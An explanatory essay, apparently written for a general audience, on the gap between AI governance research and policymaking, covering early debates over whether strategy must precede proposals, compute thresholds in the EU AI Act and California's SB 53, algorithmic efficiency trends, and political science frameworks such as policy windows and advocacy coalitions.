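# The gap between AI governance research and policy implementation

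## Where the complaint comes from and what it claims

AI governance research is the study of the rules, institutions and norms by which people steer, or could steer, artificial intelligence. Dafoe (2019), in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, described governance as the processes by which people make and carry out decisions, and included norms and institutions as well as policies and laws. The neighbouring field of AI safety deals with how to engineer a system that behaves as its makers intend. Governance researchers study questions such as who builds the system, what incentives they have and who may inspect it. Maas (2023), in *Advanced AI Governance*, divides this research into work that sets out problems, work that maps the actors who could address them and the levers those actors hold, and work that proposes concrete policies.

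Since 2017, AI governance researchers have complained that their field's research describes what governments and companies should do but seldom explains how anyone could bring it about.

Universities did much of the early work, above all Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and two centres at Cambridge. Think tanks such as the Center for a New American Security in Washington took it up, and AI companies, including DeepMind and OpenAI, hired policy researchers. Campaign groups such as ControlAI and PauseAI mostly press politicians and the public directly instead of doing research. Brundage's 2017 careers guide, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, listed eight places doing serious research on the long-term questions and called the list "nearly comprehensive". In January 2022, Clarke guessed in *The longtermist AI governance landscape* that about 60 people worked on AI governance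 out of concern for the very long-term effects of AI. By the summer of 2026, the head of CeSIA, a French think tank, estimated in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that roughly 500 people and 45 organisations worked on AI safety governance. The two estimates cover slightly different groups, but the field has clearly grown.

### The stages of policymaking

Textbooks commonly divide policymaking into five stages: agenda setting, formulation, adoption, implementation and evaluation. *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019) applies this scheme to AI. One of its passing examples, the seat belt, shows how the scheme works.

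In agenda setting, people come to see deaths in car crashes as intolerable and as something the government can and should act on. Framing matters a lot at this stage, because the same law can look like public safety or like paternalism. During formulation, officials, engineers and interest groups work out what a rule would require, such as belts in every new car and a fine for drivers who don't wear them. Adoption comes when a legislature passes the law, usually after bargaining has changed it. During implementation, manufacturers fit the belts, an agency inspects them and police officers write the fines. In evaluation, analysts check whether the law reached the people it was meant for, what it cost and whether it had unwanted effects. They also have to separate outputs, such as fines, from outcomes, such as fewer deaths, because a country can issue many fines without reducing deaths.

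Perry and Uuk acknowledge the political scientist Paul Sabatier's criticism that the scheme offers no causal theory and looks at events from the top down. In practice, the stages also overlap, as when police officers find a law unworkable and the legislature has to reopen it. The scheme is still useful for finding where a proposal stopped.

### How an endnote became a claim about a literature

Brundage had already distinguished researchers, who develop and assess ideas, from practitioners, who implement them. He encouraged people with research experience to do research, because advocates had only a "limited set of good proposals" to promote.

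A few months later, Flynn (2017) defined the two sides of this division in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. Flynn managed the AI strategy programme at the Future of Humanity Institute and had been its main recruiter. He was writing for effective altruists, people who try to direct their money and careers to where they do the most good. He used "AI strategy research" to mean the study of how humanity can best handle the arrival of advanced AI, including its political, economic and military aspects. He used "AI policy implementation" to mean "carrying out the activities necessary to safely navigate the transition", including communications, allocating funds, lobbying, politics and anything else people normally do to advance a policy. He thought most of this implementation had to wait until the strategy was clearer. He called his terms tentative and told readers to feel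 free to discard them, and the post is now labelled "No longer endorsed".

Jade Leung, who read a draft, noticed a gap between the two definitions, and Flynn printed her comment in his third endnote. She asked, "Where does the policy research feed in?", meaning research that surveys and analyses the policy mechanisms by which a strategy could best be realised. Such work would come before implementation, which she took to mean building alliances, negotiating and distributing resources. Flynn agreed that his terms had a gap. The exchange was only about definitions. Leung's question suggests that she thought somebody was doing such research, or soon would be, and she did not say that nobody was.

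The same endnote contains a category that would have addressed her complaint. Just above her comment, Flynn quoted a draft by Allan Dafoe, who compared the field to the building of a new city and divided it into four clusters. The first studies the price and strength of the steel, the second the quarrels between developers and residents, and the third the ideal master plan. The fourth, "AI policy", meant crafting the actual policies by which people would build the city. When Dafoe (2018) published the finished research agenda, *AI Governance*, the following August, the first three clusters remained but the fourth was gone. Policy drafting no longer had its own heading, though some of the cluster's questions survived elsewhere in the document. Dafoe asked how the world could get from the present to the arrangement everyone would like, and whether great powers would ever give up enough power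 to a global inspection agency.

In May 2019 Perry, an independent researcher, and Uuk, of Effective Altruism Estonia, restated Leung's point in a much stronger form. Citing Flynn's endnotes, they described a gap between studying strategy and carrying out policy, and wrote that there was "no AI policy research that identifies mechanisms for actualizing change". Leung had asked where a kind of work belongs, whereas Perry and Uuk made a claim about what a literature contains, which a single counterexample would refute.

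They supported the claim with a literature review of about a page, which relies on two earlier surveys. It covers proposals for a moratorium, a treaty, regulatory regimes, university review boards and a global surveillance system. It concludes, on the paper's second page, that "few studies" discuss how policies come about, and it names some partial exceptions, including work on governments' lack of expertise and on features of AI that make it hard to regulate. This is milder than the famous sentence on the third page, which uses "no" rather than "few" on a closely related point.

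The referees of *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* saw its weakness. In the published peer reviews, one could not find the criteria Perry and Uuk had used to choose their references, and another wanted some test of the argument, perhaps expert assessment or known cases. Perry and Uuk resubmitted the paper as an essay, "not empirical findings", and described it as the starting point of a discussion. They had read around a small field, without counting anything, and found nothing of the kind in it. That is some evidence, particularly for 2019, but it is weak support for a flat "no".

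By 2022 Clarke had named the missing category, in a spectrum of the field's work that runs from strategy research to advocacy and implementation. In the middle are "tactics research", which looks for plans that would achieve the high-level goals, and "policy development", which turns those plans into recommendations that policymakers could take up. People who do policy development decide exactly what to ask for and how to word it, which is close to the work Leung was asking about. Having names for this work does not show how much of it gets done, and one reader replied under the post that probably no idea in AI governance had yet gone all the way from strategy to implementation.

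The complaint has since changed again, almost into its opposite. The head of CeSIA argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that good proposals already exist, but companies and governments neither apply nor enforce them. If that is right, talking to a minister's adviser would do more good than writing another paper on mechanisms.

### Two gaps and three kinds of mechanism

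Some of this disagreement comes from the word "implementation". Flynn included lobbying and politics in it, so it covers everything from winning a vote to running a programme. The textbook definition that Perry and Uuk quote, "whatever is done to carry a law into effect", covers only what happens once there is a law. It is clearer to separate adoption, the decision that makes a proposal binding or official, from implementation, the work of carrying it out. The gap between research and implementation then divides into two, one before the decision and one after it.

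The gap can appear before a rule is adopted, as with DNA screening. Companies that make DNA to order could check each order for dangerous sequences. Advocates have wanted a rule requiring this for years, and the US government's AI Action Plan mentions the idea, but the head of CeSIA complained in the 2026 essay that there is still no such rule. Bills can stall at this stage too. In August 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) listed AI bills still in committee in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria.

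After adoption, the gap is between what the law requires and what officials do, which the study of twenty jurisdictions calls the "law-practice gap". *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) cites a review of public records on 45 AI requirements that bind the US federal government. The reviewers could verify that officials had implemented fewer than 40 percent of them, though the true share could be higher because an agency may comply without publishing the fact. According to the study of twenty jurisdictions, it takes fieldwork, not just documents, to find out whether the bodies named in a law ever receive the reports it requires and whether anything happens when they do.

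Research that helps with one gap may be useless for the other. A study of how committees vote could help the sponsors of the Brazilian bill, but not an American agency that has the legal duty and lacks the staff. Perry and Uuk worried about both gaps. They asked whether a government could realistically adopt an earlier author's idea of a limited AI that would watch the world and stop anyone from building superintelligence. They also asked whether the AI would still do that job after the proposal had passed through the legislature and the executive, or would drift into watching something else.

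"Mechanism" is an even looser word. In the seat-belt case, it can mean the policy instrument (the fine), the technical means (the belt), or the causal route to adoption (who persuaded the legislature to vote for the law and why its members agreed).

Writers on AI use all of these, often without saying which. A section of Dafoe's agenda headed "Institutions and Mechanisms" covers constitutional instruments, such as elections, independent courts and the division of power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) covers mostly technical or administrative mechanisms, such as a registry of AI chips or identity checks on the customers of firms that rent out computing power. It rates how feasible each one is, and warns legislators against writing laws that treat mechanisms still in need of research as if they already existed, because nobody could enforce such laws.

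Whether Perry and Uuk's sentence is true depends largely on what "mechanism" means. If a mechanism is an instrument, the sentence is false on the evidence of their own review, which cites authors who recommend a treaty, review boards and the use of tort law, under which injured people sue for damages. "Actualizing change" reads more naturally as the route to adoption, and in that sense the claim is at least plausible. A full account of a mechanism would cover who acts, under what authority, with what instrument and resources, and why they would do it. Plenty of papers could name an instrument without explaining why anyone would act, so any count of how much research "identifies mechanisms" will depend heavily on the definition used.

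People in and around the field explain the gap differently. One explanation is that the strategy remains unsettled. Muehlhauser, who led grantmaking on AI governance at the funder Open Philanthropy, reported in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) that there was very little consensus on which intermediate goals would do good. Perry and Uuk attributed the gap to neglect of how governments make policy, and proposed a subfield to study it. Another explanation is that the tools and the public expertise are missing, since an inspector cannot enforce a limit on something that nobody knows how to measure. The CeSIA essay attributes the gap to a shortage of people who argue for proposals in front of those who could adopt them. A more pessimistic explanation is that organised interests, chiefly the companies a rule would bind, decide the outcome regardless of the research. The gap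 may also be smaller than it looks, because much of the work that connects research to policy leaves no public trace. *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026) estimates that 70 percent of CeSIA's work consists of private memos and letters, each meant for a single policymaker.

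## The view that strategy must be settled before laws are proposed

On one explanation, the gap is reasonable. If nobody knows which policies would make advanced AI go well, there is little point in studying how to get a policy through a legislature, and a successful campaign could do harm. Flynn gave the fullest early statement of this view in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. He reported a "wide consensus" among his colleagues in 2017 that, apart from a few robust recommendations, people should not act on concrete policies or propose them prematurely.

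### Flynn's argument

Researchers wanted to know how an arms race in AI might develop, how openly they should publish, and whether power over advanced AI would end up with one actor or many. Flynn thought these questions were so vague and interdependent that nobody could study them by ordinary methods. He thought somebody first had to do "disentanglement research", his term for breaking them into questions that other people can answer.

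Ben Garfinkel, who commented on a draft, gave the example that AI might improve steadily, as industrial technology did, or jump from roughly its present level to far beyond human ability. The most likely course resembles neither extreme. With a good list of such scenarios, researchers could say that a policy would help in two of them and fail in a third. Garfinkel thought the field could not yet do this.

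Flynn also thought that very few people could do this work. He described it as a separate aptitude and said he had tried the work himself and failed. The only sign of the aptitude he knew was past success. His example of someone who had it was the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Because so few people did, the lawyers, lobbyists and officials who might have carried out a strategy had to wait for someone to develop it.

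The argument then relies on path dependence, which means that early choices narrow later ones. Campaigners who have just won a law will struggle to pass its opposite, and an arms race is much easier to start than to stop. This matters more because Flynn was unsure about the direction of policy, not only its details. He had heard "at least minimally plausible arguments" that competition law and wide public attention to AI's dangers might be harmful, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cyber security might be good. He did not hold these positions, and called the arguments weak. Still, if a policy may prove worse than nothing and is hard to undo, keeping the choice open has clear value.

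That left him with three recommendations to governments: fund safety research, commit to a principle of the common good, and avoid arms races. He tentatively added a fourth, joint research projects between governments, based in neutral countries and open to new members. Brundage doubted this one, replying that a big new project might leak information and politicise the subject, and that governments could instead subsidise existing developers that opened themselves to inspection. He also thought that arms races were probably bad, but that nobody knew which of the many ways to avoid one was best.

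None of the three firm recommendations contains a mechanism. "Avoid an arms race", for example, doesn't name an official, a legal power or a budget, and on Flynn's view, nobody could responsibly have specified these in 2017. In the meantime, he wanted people to take up influential positions in government and industry so that they could mobilise quickly, perhaps within a very narrow window, once the direction became clear.

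### Who still holds the view

Four years later, the direction was no clearer to Muehlhauser, whose job was to fund AI governance work. He wrote in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with veterans of the field. They disagreed even on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk of catastrophe, and he suspected that there was less agreement than a few years before. As further evidence, he noted that Open Philanthropy had struggled to find enough good grants to spend on AI governance as quickly as it wanted. He thought a few goals were clearly worth pursuing, such as some lines of technical safety research. Beyond those, he suggested that people build credibility over many years of service and prepare for a "crunch time", which he guessed would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060.

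In 2022, *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* still described a lack of strategic clarity, with disagreement over both background assumptions and what to do. The same year, Clarke wrote in *The longtermist AI governance landscape* that although insights may seem to flow from strategy down to policy, researchers should also consider whether their work could inform a politically feasible proposal. That undercuts the idea of a strict sequence, because strategists need some knowledge that comes only from people who have tried to make policy.

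It is hard to find anyone in 2025 or 2026 who publicly defends the strong version of this view, that people should hold back concrete proposals until the strategy is settled. Even Flynn no longer endorses his post, though the label on it doesn't include a reason. Practice has moved towards making concrete proposals. In August 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published proposals for American regulation in *How to pace the US frontier* after working on them for "the better part of a week". They called the proposals tentative and hoped that discussion would produce something sturdier within months. AI companies also make specific requests. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked in June for governments to have the power to block risky models.

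The uncertainty behind the old view remains. People who work on AI still disagree about Muehlhauser's question of faster or slower progress, but many of them now propose laws anyway.

### The reply under Flynn's post

In a long comment replying to Flynn, one reader accepted that early mistakes can be hard to correct, but denied that waiting would bring certainty. The reader argued that problems like these never become fully clear, so at some point more research is no longer worthwhile. Delay can also do direct harm, as it did to the people who died before cities adopted sanitary standards.

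The reader's main argument against Flynn also relied on path dependence. If early choices stick, so will those made by other people, most of whom are less careful. China had just released a national AI strategy, Washington think tanks were hiring, and the reader predicted that if AI strategists did nothing, the result would be "less considered policy" instead of no policy. People who arrive early also gain standing that latecomers lack, and they can frame the subject for officials who have no view yet, for instance as a matter of safety before anyone presents it as one of military advantage. A published proposal also attracts critics, who improve it during the years that usually pass before anything becomes law.

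The logic seems right. Path dependence makes a bad law more harmful, but that is a reason to wait only if nobody else will legislate in the meantime. That condition was not met. The United States government issued a wide-ranging executive order on AI in 2023, the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 and California passed a law on the most advanced models in 2025, all without an agreed strategy. In 2025, Jason Green-Lowe, who led a lobbying group in Washington, was still responding to people who wanted to wait.

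Like the reader, Flynn and Muehlhauser wanted people to gain positions and credibility early. They disagreed with the reader about whether people can do this without proposing anything, and the exchange contains no evidence on that point.

The reader also made a claim that is easier to test: early errors are useful if they are reversible, because people learn from them while the stakes are low. The reader admitted that nobody knows in advance which errors are reversible, and suggested research on that question.

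### Compute thresholds as a test

A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations a developer can use to train a model before extra legal duties apply. Lawmakers adopted such thresholds while the strategic questions were still open, and evidence is now arriving on how well they chose.

The attraction of the measure is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, whereas anyone who wants to test what a model can do has to wait until the model exists. A language model learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. The usual estimate is therefore:

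training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text, about the scale of the largest model in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25, operations. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, the formula counts only those. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises on tasks and receives rewards for good results.

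Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning and other later training. Developers must publish a report when they release a model above that threshold, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework. The example model is subject to the EU's systemic-risk duties but not to SB 53.

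### How fast the numbers age

A fixed threshold ages because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single capability number for each model, *C*, and related it to training computation, *F*:

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

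*k* is the gain in capability from extra computation, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To separate the two, they looked at three families of Meta's models, because Meta had trained the models in each family the same way and changed mainly the scale. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

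At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations when a law was passed would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. The compute required would fall below California's threshold almost immediately and below the European threshold after about 15 months.

The sixfold figure is uncertain. Estimates from the separate families were between about fourfold and twentyfold a year, and the full range of uncertainty ran from no gain to fiftyfold. The table shows how much depends on the rate. It includes the much slower rate that Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found for image recognition, where the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 system had fallen 44-fold in seven years.

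| Yearly fall in computation needed | What took 10^26 takes after one year | After two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (image recognition, 2012–2019) | 5.8 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 | over 4 years |
| 4-fold (lowest single-family estimate) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| 6-fold (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 20-fold (highest single-family estimate) | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |

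Two complications probably make the problem worse. Ho and colleagues assumed the same rate at every scale because they lacked data, but many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a technique saves almost nothing at 10^20 operations but cuts the computation required fourfold at 10^25. The requirement could then fall faster near the legal thresholds than elsewhere. Ho and colleagues also left out distilled models, which learn from the output of larger ones and can have considerable ability even when their own training runs were small.

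So lawmakers could tell by 2020 that any fixed number would become outdated, but not how soon. If they had waited for a precise rate, they would have waited past the end of 2025, when the published range was still one to fifty.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Developers usually keep their training computation secret. On 4 December 2026, however, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, had used fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A participant in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, noted that the figure included reinforcement learning, so it is comparable with the total that SB 53 uses.

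Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that a rule relying on 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside regulation. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on his remarks, adds that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June, it had recommended 10^25. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believed Anthropic trained more efficiently.

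The Californian law could still apply to Anthropic and its most powerful systems despite the disclosure. The disclosure covered only "most" models, and one commenter in the LessWrong discussion guessed that the company's largest, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26 operations. The law's publication duties don't cover the smaller models, some of which were at the frontier when they came out. A company that trained only efficient, smaller models could fall outside the law altogether.

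### Whether the mistake can be corrected

The drafters of both laws expected the thresholds to become outdated. In Europe, the Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a rule it issues itself, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a few months. The Act lists "algorithmic improvements" as a reason for doing so. The Commission can also move a model that falls below the threshold into the stricter category if it has equivalent capabilities, taking into account factors such as test results and the number of users. An outdated threshold therefore gives European officials more work, but they can still apply the stricter rules to a dangerous model that falls below it.

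California's procedure is slower. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The department cannot make the change. Legislators would have to pass a bill, and an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. At a sixfold yearly rate, a number that was right at the time of the recommendation would be about six times too high when it took effect. Opening the law to amendment would also give companies a chance to weaken the rest of it. Californian officials also cannot add a capable model that falls below the threshold.

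So the mistake can be corrected in both places, though in California the correction may always come a year or more late. This is much milder than the lock-in Flynn feared, because changing an exponent does not require anyone to pass the opposite of the original law or admit that it was a bad idea.

The history of the number still gives him some support. President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10^26 as its trigger for reporting to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which shows how easily some policies can be reversed, yet the same figure reappeared in SB 53 that autumn. Legislators may have had good reasons to keep it, but it is plausible that a figure first chosen under great uncertainty had become the default. If so, people who publish tentative numbers should expect some of them to remain in use.

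Replacing computation with a better measure would be harder than changing the exponent, because experts disagree about what should replace it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that companies set themselves limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of a shared measure but listed drawbacks to this one. Radar Digital reported that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, although their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 140. A limit on loss alone might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks. Anthropic would combine tests of what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes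 to building its successors.

The old advice to wait applies more strongly to treaties. A legislature can lower a threshold by changing one line of a law, but a treaty based on counting and inspecting computing power would need inspectors, equipment and the consent of several governments. Those governments could not easily switch to another measure later. backslashN called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for most such proposals. The commenter who guessed at the size of Mythos and Fable was less sure, because much depends on how much computation the most dangerous capabilities will need.

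Legislation may also have helped produce the evidence that its drafters lacked. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the figures would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, but said he was releasing them partly because they were important for regulation. If the law had not already set a threshold, the company would have had less reason to say whether its models were above or below it. This is a single case of voluntary disclosure, but it fits the reader's 2017 prediction better than Flynn's sequence, in which strategic questions are answered before laws are made.

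## The view that researchers must study how policy is made

Perry and Uuk thought that researchers were choosing badly which policies to propose, because they asked which policy would reduce the risk from AI but rarely asked what would happen to it in a legislature. They proposed a subfield called "AI policymaking strategy", which would study how governments make policy and draw lessons for policy design, advocacy and AI governance as a whole.

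They wanted political knowledge to influence research from the start, not just to help sell finished ideas. Some proposals cannot pass, some are changed so much before passing that they do something else, and others lose to a cheaper option. Excluding these "vastly reduces the space of possible solutions", so researchers who ignore politics may spend years comparing policies that no government would consider.

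The order of proposals matters too. Creating an advisory body requires little political capital and may make a later law easier to pass. A government can also act indirectly. A strict privacy law would reduce the data available for training and might slow AI development without mentioning AI. Changing the government's procedures so that it can respond faster to new technology could help every later proposal, though it would not reduce any risk directly.

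All this assumes that theories of policymaking can tell researchers something useful in advance. Perry and Uuk borrowed several, mostly from American political science.

### Policy windows

Perry and Uuk used the multiple streams framework, which the political scientist John Kingdon developed in the 1980s, to explain how an issue reaches a government's agenda. It treats problems, policies and politics as "streams" that develop mostly independently. The problem stream contains the conditions that people want the government to address. Statistics can draw attention to a condition gradually, and a "focusing event" can do so overnight. Perry and Uuk gave the example of the program AlphaGo beating the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which caused a stir in China. The policy stream contains the proposals that specialists circulate and revise, most of which fail because they are unworkable, too expensive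 or in conflict with decision-makers' values. The politics stream contains the public mood, campaigns and changes of government.

A policy window is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Suppose a terrorist uses a chatbot to design a virus and orders the DNA from a company. If a law on screening such orders has already been drafted and a new president has promised to prevent biological attacks, a policy entrepreneur, someone who works to connect problems, proposals and political opportunities, could get the draft onto the agenda. Without the draft, legislators might pass something worse or move on. A window can also close before a proposal becomes law. Bill Clinton made health-care reform a priority of his 1992 campaign, but the window closed when his administration failed to pass the bill.

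Flynn had also expected a narrow window, and wanted people to prepare for it by taking up influential positions. In Kingdon's framework, somebody must also have a proposal ready to use, which gives researchers a reason to work out detailed proposals before they have settled the strategy.

Perry and Uuk also argue that decision-makers have little time and unclear preferences, and that more information doesn't solve this. They quote the political scientist Nikolaos Zahariadis, who used AIDS as an example. Research can show how the disease spreads, but not whether it is a medical, educational, political or moral issue. Policy entrepreneurs compete to supply that interpretation. Campaigners against autonomous weapons got little press for "armed quadcopters", so they renamed them "slaughterbots", released a short film and got much more coverage. Perry and Uuk think that people working on AI risk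 may have to accept such tactics, though they wonder about the long-run effects.

In an experiment reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff emailed about 7,300 American state legislators in late 2021 to invite them to a webinar on AI. They randomly assigned legislators to receive either a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or expert information with a fact sheet. A control group received only a description of the organisation behind the email. Engagement, measured by clicks, registrations and attendance, was 34 percent higher with stories and 28 percent higher with expert information than in the control group. Ethical and economic framings did equally well. Their later account, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), adds that legislators engaged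 more in states that had not yet passed any AI law.

Stories and facts both worked, which counts against the idea that information is useless to busy politicians. The experiment can't show which framing would have produced a better law, or any law, because clicking on a link doesn't commit a legislator to anything.

Framing may matter more for whom policymakers listen to. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, distinguished economic, geopolitical and ethical frames in American debates about AI, and found that the public influenced policymakers' attention only when it discussed the economic side.

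A weakness of the multiple streams framework is that analysts can nearly always find a window after a policy has passed. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, treat the launch of ChatGPT as a focusing event, which is reasonable, but nobody could have planned around its date. Some studies also apply the framework very loosely. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), a study of the Arab Gulf monarchies, finds the problem and policy streams connected in Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Oman, mainly because each has a national development plan and an AI strategy that fits it. Almost any country with both documents would pass that test. The framework works better as a checklist for preparation than as a way to predict when a law will pass.

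### Coalitions and beliefs

Paul Sabatier, who criticised the five-stage model of policymaking, helped to develop an alternative called the advocacy coalition framework. In this framework, officials, campaigners, companies and researchers who share beliefs form coalitions. Members coordinate for years, often without a common organisation, and compete with other coalitions for control of a policy area. An outside shock, such as an election or a disaster, can change which coalition dominates.

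The framework sorts beliefs into three layers. Deep core beliefs concern basic values, such as whether liberty matters more than equality. Policy core beliefs apply those values to one area, such as whether a government should be able to stop a company from releasing an AI model. Secondary beliefs cover details and procedures, such as whether the compute threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26 operations. People rarely change their deeper beliefs, but they need less evidence and bargaining to change secondary ones. Anthropic could move from one threshold to the other without changing its mind about regulation. A campaigner who wants to split an opposing coalition, or make a deal with it, should therefore start with the details.

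Rival coalitions interpret the same evidence differently, and each may come to see the other as "evil". If that is right, another report on AI risk will mostly persuade people who already agree. It helps if researchers act early, before coalitions form.

Researchers have since looked for these coalitions. In *The dynamics of AI policymaking in the US*, Müller-Perron and a co-author found two during the Biden administration, "innovation regulationists" who wanted minimal rules and "ethical regulationists" who wanted stricter ones. The study uses their competition to explain why binding American regulation remained limited. *The Dragon's Global AI Dream* (2025) applies the framework to China, using news coverage from 2013 onwards to trace how companies and civic groups formed coalitions and influenced the country's role in global AI governance.

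*Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes a more experimental method, in which language models play the parties that a bill would affect. Each model judges whether the bill would benefit or harm its party. In one version, it then chooses others to persuade or ally with, sends a message of at most 150 characters, reads any messages sent to it and gives a final judgement. Someone drafting a bill could use the simulation to look for unexpected allies. Relying on it for much more than that would be risky, since real coalitions depend on money, trust and years of contact.

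### Agreement without shared reasons

Some people who want AI regulation worry mainly about present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and others about catastrophes from much more capable systems. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, argued that these groups could still support the same policies through what constitutional lawyers call an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which the parties agree on what to do and leave open why. Stix and Maas thought this suitable when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. Their best-known precedent is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments could support without sharing a philosophy.

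Rules against AI-generated disinformation are one of their examples. Someone concerned about next year's election could support them, and so could someone who thinks a society unable to agree on facts will handle advanced AI badly. They also suggested limits on military AI, norms for publishing research that others could misuse, and protection against systems that manipulate what people see and believe. Both groups would also benefit from knowing how issues reach the political agenda and where regulatory capture is likely. Perry and Uuk wanted a subfield that would study similar questions.

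This partly answers Flynn, because people who can agree on a law while disagreeing on strategy need not settle the strategy first. But it works only for policies that both sides think are good. An incomplete agreement will not help two people who disagree about whether faster AI progress is safer to agree on a policy that would slow it down.

Stix and Maas used three historical cases to argue that researchers influence policy more when they are united. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003 and, in Stix and Maas's view, missed a chance to influence policy. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 and agreed on standards for work with recombinant DNA. A community of natural and social scientists that opposed anti-missile defences kept a high level of consensus on concrete goals and prepared the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. These cases are suggestive, but three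 selected cases cannot show how often united experts fail, and the superpowers had their own reasons to sign the treaty.

Stix and Maas acknowledged that an agreement that leaves out the reasons behind it has drawbacks. It may collapse when circumstances change, because nobody knows exactly what it covers. It may also end a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. And people may agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI", which hides their differences and commits nobody to anything. Stix and Maas called this a "worst-of-both-worlds" outcome, and recommended tying any agreement to a concrete measure, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

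### How the type of policy affects the politics

The political scientist Theodore Lowi thought that the kind of policy proposed determines the kind of politics around it, which reverses the usual order of explanation. Perry and Uuk explained what this means for regulation and redistribution. The other two rows of the table follow Lowi's general scheme.

| Type | What the government does | AI example | Likely politics |
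|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory | Restricts or encourages behaviour | Safety standards for developers | Regulators, experts and companies argue, mostly out of public view |
| Redistributive | Moves wealth between large groups | A basic income for people who lose work to AI | A national fight between those who gain and those who pay |
| Distributive | Pays for projects that benefit one group | Grants for safety research | Recipients lobby for the money and few people object to the cost |
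| Constituency | Changes the structure or rules of government | A new AI agency | Officials and parties compete over powers |

Two policies may reduce the same risk and still need very different campaigns. A basic income needs a mass movement, while safety standards may need a few respected engineers who can explain them to a committee.

But the politics of one type of policy can change. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 American state legislators and studied debates over AI laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022. They chose regulation because the two parties usually disagree on it, and found broad support from both. Neither party was yet associated with the issue, and both listened to academics.

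Advocates also used what Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". A policy subsystem is the set of officials, interest groups and specialists who regularly deal with one subject, such as insurance or policing. Because AI touches many subjects, advocates could choose one on which the parties were not already fighting. These opportunities grew rarer as AI became tied to subjects on which the parties had fixed positions, lobbying became better organised, and lawmakers moved from mild measures to tougher ones. Lowi's typology alone would not have predicted this change.

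Only about 2 percent of the legislators contacted answered the study's survey, and its cases are all laws that passed, so they cannot show whether failed bills had the same features. Still, the study supports Perry and Uuk's point about timing, since a proposal that both parties could accept in 2020 might start a partisan fight a few years later.

### What implementation requires

For the period after adoption, Perry and Uuk took a list of conditions from earlier research on policies that had worked. The AI examples here come mainly from compute thresholds:

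- The policy has a sound theory of how to make the target group behave as intended. A fixed threshold does only moderately well, because developers can build capable models below it.
- Its instructions are unambiguous. "More than 10^26 operations" is much clearer than "a dangerous model".
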